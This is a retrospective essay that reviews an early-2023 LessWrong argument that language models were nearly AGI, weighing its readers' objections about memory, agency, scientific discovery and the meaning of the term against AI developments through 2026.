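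The *Remote Labor Index* gives some idea of how close AI is to that standard. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, but the best model still fails more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out all work that people have to do in person.

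By this measure, some people have lowered the bar. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Brockman's claim was premature by the definition in OpenAI's own charter.

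Such announcements explain why other critics complain that companies have watered the term down. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) calls AGI "a term of hype". The research firm Forrester sides with Philosophy Bear, complaining in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that people keep moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Forrester did write down its criteria in advance, in August 2025. But its definition requires software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and sets no level of performance. A system could meet it while working much worse than a person, so Forrester's disagreement with OpenAI's charter is about the definition and doesn't show that anyone moved the goalposts.

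### The AI effect

The essay ends with an old joke, that intelligence is whatever we can't get computers to do at the moment. It goes back to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter made a version about AI, rather than intelligence, famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). People now call this habit of redefining intelligence the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter argues that people downgrade whatever machines master in order to keep humans special.

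A more charitable explanation is that the bar moved because people corrected a mistake. They had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved them wrong, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. The same defence is harder to use against language models, because they can write code, translate and answer medical questions.

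The Turing test has become a better example of possible bar-shifting since the essay appeared. Once models began to pass it, Jones and Bergen wrote that their results raised questions about how well the test measures intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen proposed using it to study whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposed a replacement, the Turing-AGI Test. But doubts about the test are much older than the models. Searle argued in 1980, and the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that imitating conversation doesn't require understanding.

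To prove that people shifted the bar, Philosophy Bear would need to show that the same people accepted a test beforehand and rejected it after a machine passed. The essay instead compares Turing with forecasters who wrote seventy years later. One commenter doubted there had ever been a clear bar to move.

Philosophy Bear also says that bar-shifting is part of why progress in machine learning keeps surprising people. Todd (2026) confirms the surprise in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had nearly all expected too little. But people can underestimate progress without changing any definition, and the forecasters who expected AI to complete the weak list by January 2026 overestimated it.

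### A fixed standard

Dan Hendrycks, who led the development of both MMLU and APPS, later tried to settle the definition. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), he and his colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" and propose that it mean matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory of human abilities to choose ten equally weighted areas, such as mathematics, reading and writing, working memory and visual processing, and test AI in them with adapted tests of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

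On this scale, the word "nearly" in the essay's title looks wrong. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3 or PaLM, so Great Palm would probably have scored below 27%, and continuous learning could have added only about ten points. Vision and hearing make up a fifth of the score, so neither a text-only model nor a deafblind person could get more than 80%, which is the kind of limit Philosophy Bear dislikes. But the essay was right about what was missing, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models' most serious weakness was storing new long-term memories.

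## What did readers answer, and how have their objections held up?

Philosophy Bear asked readers for counterexamples, and several of the 13 comments under the essay offered one. None of the comments appears to be a reply from Philosophy Bear, who had welcomed comments in the preface to help rewrite the essay. Readers also disagreed with each other, including about whether continuous learning mattered as much as the essay claimed.

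### Memory

One commenter expected longer context windows to largely make up for models' lack of continuous learning. The chip company Cerebras said it could handle windows of 50,000 tokens, 24 times the length of GPT-3's. The commenter estimated this at 30,000 to 40,000 words, about what a person could type in a day without rest. A model could therefore spend the equivalent of a day reasoning in writing about one problem, and its developers could add its reports to the next round of training data. That would be retraining, not continuous learning in Philosophy Bear's sense. A few days later, a reader of Logan Zoellner's post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don’t call it that)* went further, writing that day-long windows seemed to make longer-term memory unnecessary.

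Context windows have since grown far beyond 50,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth at 30 times a year, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes windows of more than a million tokens. But Epoch AI still considers them too short for much continual learning, for example when a model's work is recorded as screenshots. Long windows also require much more computation, because a standard transformer compares every token with every earlier one. A window of a million tokens, about 490 times as long as GPT-3's, needs roughly 240,000 times as many comparisons.

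Like a longer window, most of the other substitutes for continuous learning change only the text that the model processes, not its parameters.

| Method | How it works | What carries over to the next session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The model processes more text at once | Nothing, unless a program saves the text | Cost rises steeply with length |
| Stored notes | The model writes to a file and reads it later | The notes | The model may note the wrong things, or use notes where they don't belong |
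| Retrieval | A search program pastes relevant documents into the window | The documents | The search may miss what matters |
| Further training | The software adjusts the parameters | Whatever the model has learned | New learning can damage old |

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* accepts that the model itself stays frozen under the first three methods, but suggests that this may not matter in practice, just as engineers could build aeroplanes with engines and fixed wings without working out how to flap. *When Memories Get Good* expected this kind of memory to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models were getting better at judging which notes are relevant. In its example, Claude ignored an irrelevant stored note about apples, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

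Others doubt that text in a context window can teach a model anything new. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* offers a thought experiment in which a model with no training in linear algebra is given several textbooks on it in its context window. Almost every sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, so the post predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* similarly suggests that examples in the window may only prompt a model to use ideas from its training. It also observes that models do all their work as if in their first hour on the job.

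Some companies do change the parameters. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman of the startup Engram agrees with an interviewer's description of an agent that keeps learning from whatever a customer adds to its workspace. The interviewer mentions LoRA, a technique that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, the addition can be the product of two tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold only 65,536 numbers. This takes little enough computation to repeat for each customer, and comes closer to what Philosophy Bear described. Combining what the copies learn would be harder. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* doubts that developers could merge a model that had worked as an accountant with one that had worked as a therapist, and points out that the accountant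 model would also have learned its clients' private details.

Three years after the essay, people in the field still named continuous learning as a main gap. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls its absence one of the biggest obstacles to truly general models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reached this view after more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and blamed missing abilities, not stodgy managers, for the slow uptake of AI in large companies. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave its progress in mathematics as a major reason. Mathematics may be a favourable case, though, because a problem and the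 attempts at it can often fit in a context window, unlike the experience a person builds up over months in a job.

Another reader disputed the essay's one concession, arguing that somebody with amnesia "probably remains generally intelligent", so perhaps an AGI doesn't need continuous learning either. This applies Philosophy Bear's own argument about Helen Keller to memory. If the objection is right, Great Palm would already be an AGI and the "nearly" in the title would be too cautious.

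The comparison is not exact, because amnesia rarely stops all new learning. Henry Molaison, the most famous patient, could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Great Palm's parameters would not change at all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also compares current models to people with amnesia, but treats the condition as a serious defect. Both uses are reasonable, because a person with severe amnesia is intelligent but would struggle in most jobs. The missing ability therefore matters much more under OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work, than under the essay's.

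### Agency

The longest exchange was about agency, the ability to decide what to do and then do it. One commenter called this the biggest missing piece, because deciding what to write about next "isn't even a theoretical part" of what a text model does. Another replied that this would not be a problem if people interacted with the model constantly, since it would then be acting constantly. Someone answered that the physical world also responds to people all the time, and nobody calls the Earth an intelligence. The last person to reply said that the Earth can't understand new concepts or solve problems, whereas a model could imitate what a person would say, and machines or people could carry out its words.

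One reader wondered why voters on LessWrong favoured continuous learning but rejected agency, when the two might be connected. The reader gave the example of a model that explains at length, in good Danish, that it can't speak Danish. If the model could learn from its own answers, it might stop contradicting itself, and people might then see it as an agent.

The agents that developers later built show that the first commenter was wrong about the theory. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished. Deciding what to do next is part of predicting the next piece of text, and the model doesn't need constant messages from people.

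Such a loop would probably not have made Great Palm a good agent, because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 95%. Developers have made models more reliable partly by letting them attempt practice tasks and adjusting the parameters after each success or failure. According to *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, the length of software tasks that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months and reached around two hours by August 2025.

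The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year when working with coding agents took off at OpenAI, as it did almost everywhere else. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These agents decide what to do next, though people still assign the tasks. They might not satisfy another of the essay's commenters, who expected a general intelligence to want to shape the world.

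### Scientific discovery

The same commenter asked whether Great Palm could make scientific advances, and if so, how. For the models of 2022, the answer is almost certainly no. Readers of Zoellner's post asked ChatGPT, a newer system than GPT-3, to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, a standard school exercise. One reader got a proof that soon included the false statement that 2 is not a rational number. Another got a different proof that started well but went wrong near the end. Better long-term memory would not have prevented either mistake. Reliable reasoning was also missing, which counts against the essay's claim that continuous learning was the only obvious gap.

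Failing to make a scientific advance is not a counterexample by the essay's standard, however, because Philosophy Bear compared Great Palm with the average literate human, and most people never make one.

By 2026 AI systems were making such advances. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the disproof. The conjecture concerns the shortest route between two corners of a many-dimensional solid, travelling along its edges. A cube, for example, has six flat sides, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. For a solid with *n* flat sides, the conjecture held that the distance between any two corners never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The disproof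 shows that every such limit fails for some solid. The result matters in practice because the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, searches for the best solution by moving along such edges.

The commenter also suspected that models lacked a "knowledge synthesizing capability", because they had read vast amounts of biology, mathematics and philosophy without producing the new insights that combining them ought to allow. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* made a similar complaint in 2025, that models were solving extremely difficult mathematical problems mostly by long brute-force calculation or by knowing an obscure theorem that made the problem easy. But finding the right obscure theorem also makes use of wide reading, and few mathematicians know enough theorems to do it as often.

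### What is the label for?

One commenter asked what calling GPT an AGI would let anybody predict, such as whether ChatGPT would beat them at chess or take over the world. The commenter also asked whether, if it didn't, that would tell them anything about the next AGI. This objection has held up well. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that definitions differ on whether AGI must match or exceed people, and on whether it must do so at all tasks or only most cognitive ones. Toner adds that these differences might not have mattered if AI had advanced smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. But progress has been uneven. AI can now settle famous mathematical problems, yet the best model still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so whether it counts as AGI depends heavily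 on the definition.

The same commenter predicted that anyone who called GPT an AGI would have to invent a name for the next goal. Willison joked in 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help train their successors, was OpenAI's "new AGI".

This commenter also gave the best defence of bar-shifting, arguing that ChatGPT made it reasonable to conclude that fluent talk was a poor test of understanding, just as people had concluded about chess. People had assumed that a machine able to talk sensibly about everything would probably understand everything. ChatGPT talked very well and knew a lot, but it was worse than a person at gathering useful information or working out what somebody wanted. It reminded the commenter of a computer-controlled character in a video game. Because the commenter named particular failures, anyone can check whether later models still have them.

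The reader who doubted that there had ever been a clear bar to move thought the Metaculus lists were valuable yardsticks and asked Philosophy Bear for a crisper definition. The request was fair. *Verbal parity* appeared less than a day after the essay, but it defines a different and much harder milestone. The reader also called the lists easy to measure, which was too generous given the later disputes about what counts as passing a Turing test.

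*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* supports the idea that there was no good bar, using the example of a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away agree that they need plane tickets, and they don't have to settle what they mean by a holiday there until the trip approaches. If AGI is similar, people left the term vague for decades because they didn't need to be precise, and they began arguing about it when machines got close.

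A better definition probably wouldn't end the arguments. At New Year 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, rejected the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, and called for clearer milestones. But in the discussion of *AGI is Here*, a later LessWrong post, one participant argued that even a crisp definition becomes vague in use, because people are tempted to call a system close enough when it falls short only in a few ways that don't seem important.

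### The hybrid model and the readers who agreed

Two readers were puzzled that the essay credited GPT-3 with better writing than PaLM, and the commenter who asked about science also asked what either model could add to the other. Their doubts were justified, since PaLM already did what GPT-3 did. One of the puzzled readers suggested a better hypothetical model, with as many parameters as PaLM and as much training text as Chinchilla, which Google's sister company DeepMind had introduced in 2022. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and it outperformed much larger models. PaLM had about 1.4 tokens per parameter, so more text would probably have improved it. Using the reader's hypothetical would not have affected the essay's argument.

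Two other readers largely agreed with Philosophy Bear but expected different things to follow. One believed that AI was progressing without major jumps. The other thought it was close to a threshold beyond which it could improve itself at an accelerating rate ("foom") instead of slowing towards a limit ("fizzle"). The outcome depends on how each round of improvement affects the next. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but if each brings more than the last, the total has no limit.

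AI was already helping to improve AI at the time. ML & AI Safety Updates' *AI improving AI* (2023), a newsletter from the first week of January, reported 11 major research projects in which machine-learning systems improved other such systems. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles for training another model. OpenAI's agents are doing the same kind of work on a much larger scale in 2026, so the reader who expected self-improvement was right about the direction, but "on the brink" was premature. Nearly four years later, OpenAI's figures show agents completing more research tasks, but they don't establish that each generation of AI speeds up the next by more than the one before did.

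### Zoellner's "2022 was the year AGI arrived"

Zoellner published the post on 4 January 2023, five days after Philosophy Bear's essay. It scored about the same as the essay (102 points to 105) but drew more comments (60 to 13), probably because it made a bolder claim. Zoellner wrote that AI had passed the intelligence of an average human in 2022, and cited many separate systems that could program, draw, compose music or play the board games Stratego and Diplomacy. Philosophy Bear had argued about a single text-only model, and had claimed only that language models were "nearly" AGIs.

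To connect these results, Zoellner proposed a rule of thumb that a large AI laboratory can reach average human performance on a task with current techniques if it invests enough. Zoellner admitted that nobody could falsify this. For example, a defender of the rule can explain any failure at *Montezuma's Revenge* by saying that no laboratory has tried hard enough.

The most detailed reply, apparently by the user jbash, accused Zoellner of picking favourable examples, arguing that coding contests set tightly bounded problems with thorough tests and that image generators produced many failures for each good picture. After hours with ChatGPT, jbash found that it could follow a chain of simple inferences and still give an obviously wrong answer. Another reader asked how a person with a low IQ would do in the same conversations, which is a fair question when the standard is human. Zoellner's own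 IQ evidence was poor. A reader who tried the test found that it had 40 true-or-false questions and charged $20 to see the result.

Other readers objected to the word "general". One saw a huge difference between a method that can solve general problems and one that can do so after the world's leading engineers have worked on it for months or years. This objection doesn't apply to Great Palm, which would have to attempt every task itself. Another reader complained that Zoellner had lowered the bar, arguing that an AGI ought to learn new tasks from a few examples or none.

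A more sympathetic commenter compared the systems of 2022 with the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, which flew a few hundred feet and broke on its fourth flight. People count it as the first aeroplane because it led to useful ones. If the same kind of research produces powerful AGI, people may later say that AGI arrived in 2022, or even 2019. On this view, nobody could have settled the question at the time, and Philosophy Bear's critics may have judged too early.

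Another commenter defined AGI as a system capable of "autonomous progress", meaning it could invent the technology of the distant future given enough time. No collection of human skills, however large, is enough for this. The definition explains better than the essay does why continuous learning matters, since a system that retains nothing can't build on its own discoveries.

Predictions on both sides of the discussion went wrong. Zoellner imagined a GPT-4 with 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and a commenter objected that a model of roughly that size would need more than two quadrillion tokens of training text. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives the best public estimate of GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. Another commenter insisted that AI would never drive cars. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than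 humans* that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026.

### Later links to the essay

Only four LessWrong posts appear in the list of pages that link to Philosophy Bear's essay, and one of them is *Verbal parity*. The others are *What career advice do you give to software engineers?* (posted the day after the essay), the newsletter *AI improving AI*, and *The Fork in the Road* (March 2025). None of them scored more than 16 points.

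The newsletter covered the essay in two sentences, based on the comparison with Helen Keller. According to the newsletter, putting sights and sounds into words "will make the models highly capable" with those too. Philosophy Bear had written only that Great Palm "may be able to do some of these things". The newsletter also left out continuous learning. The *Nature* commentary of 2026 uses several of the essay's arguments, but they were common by then, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Chen and colleagues had read it.
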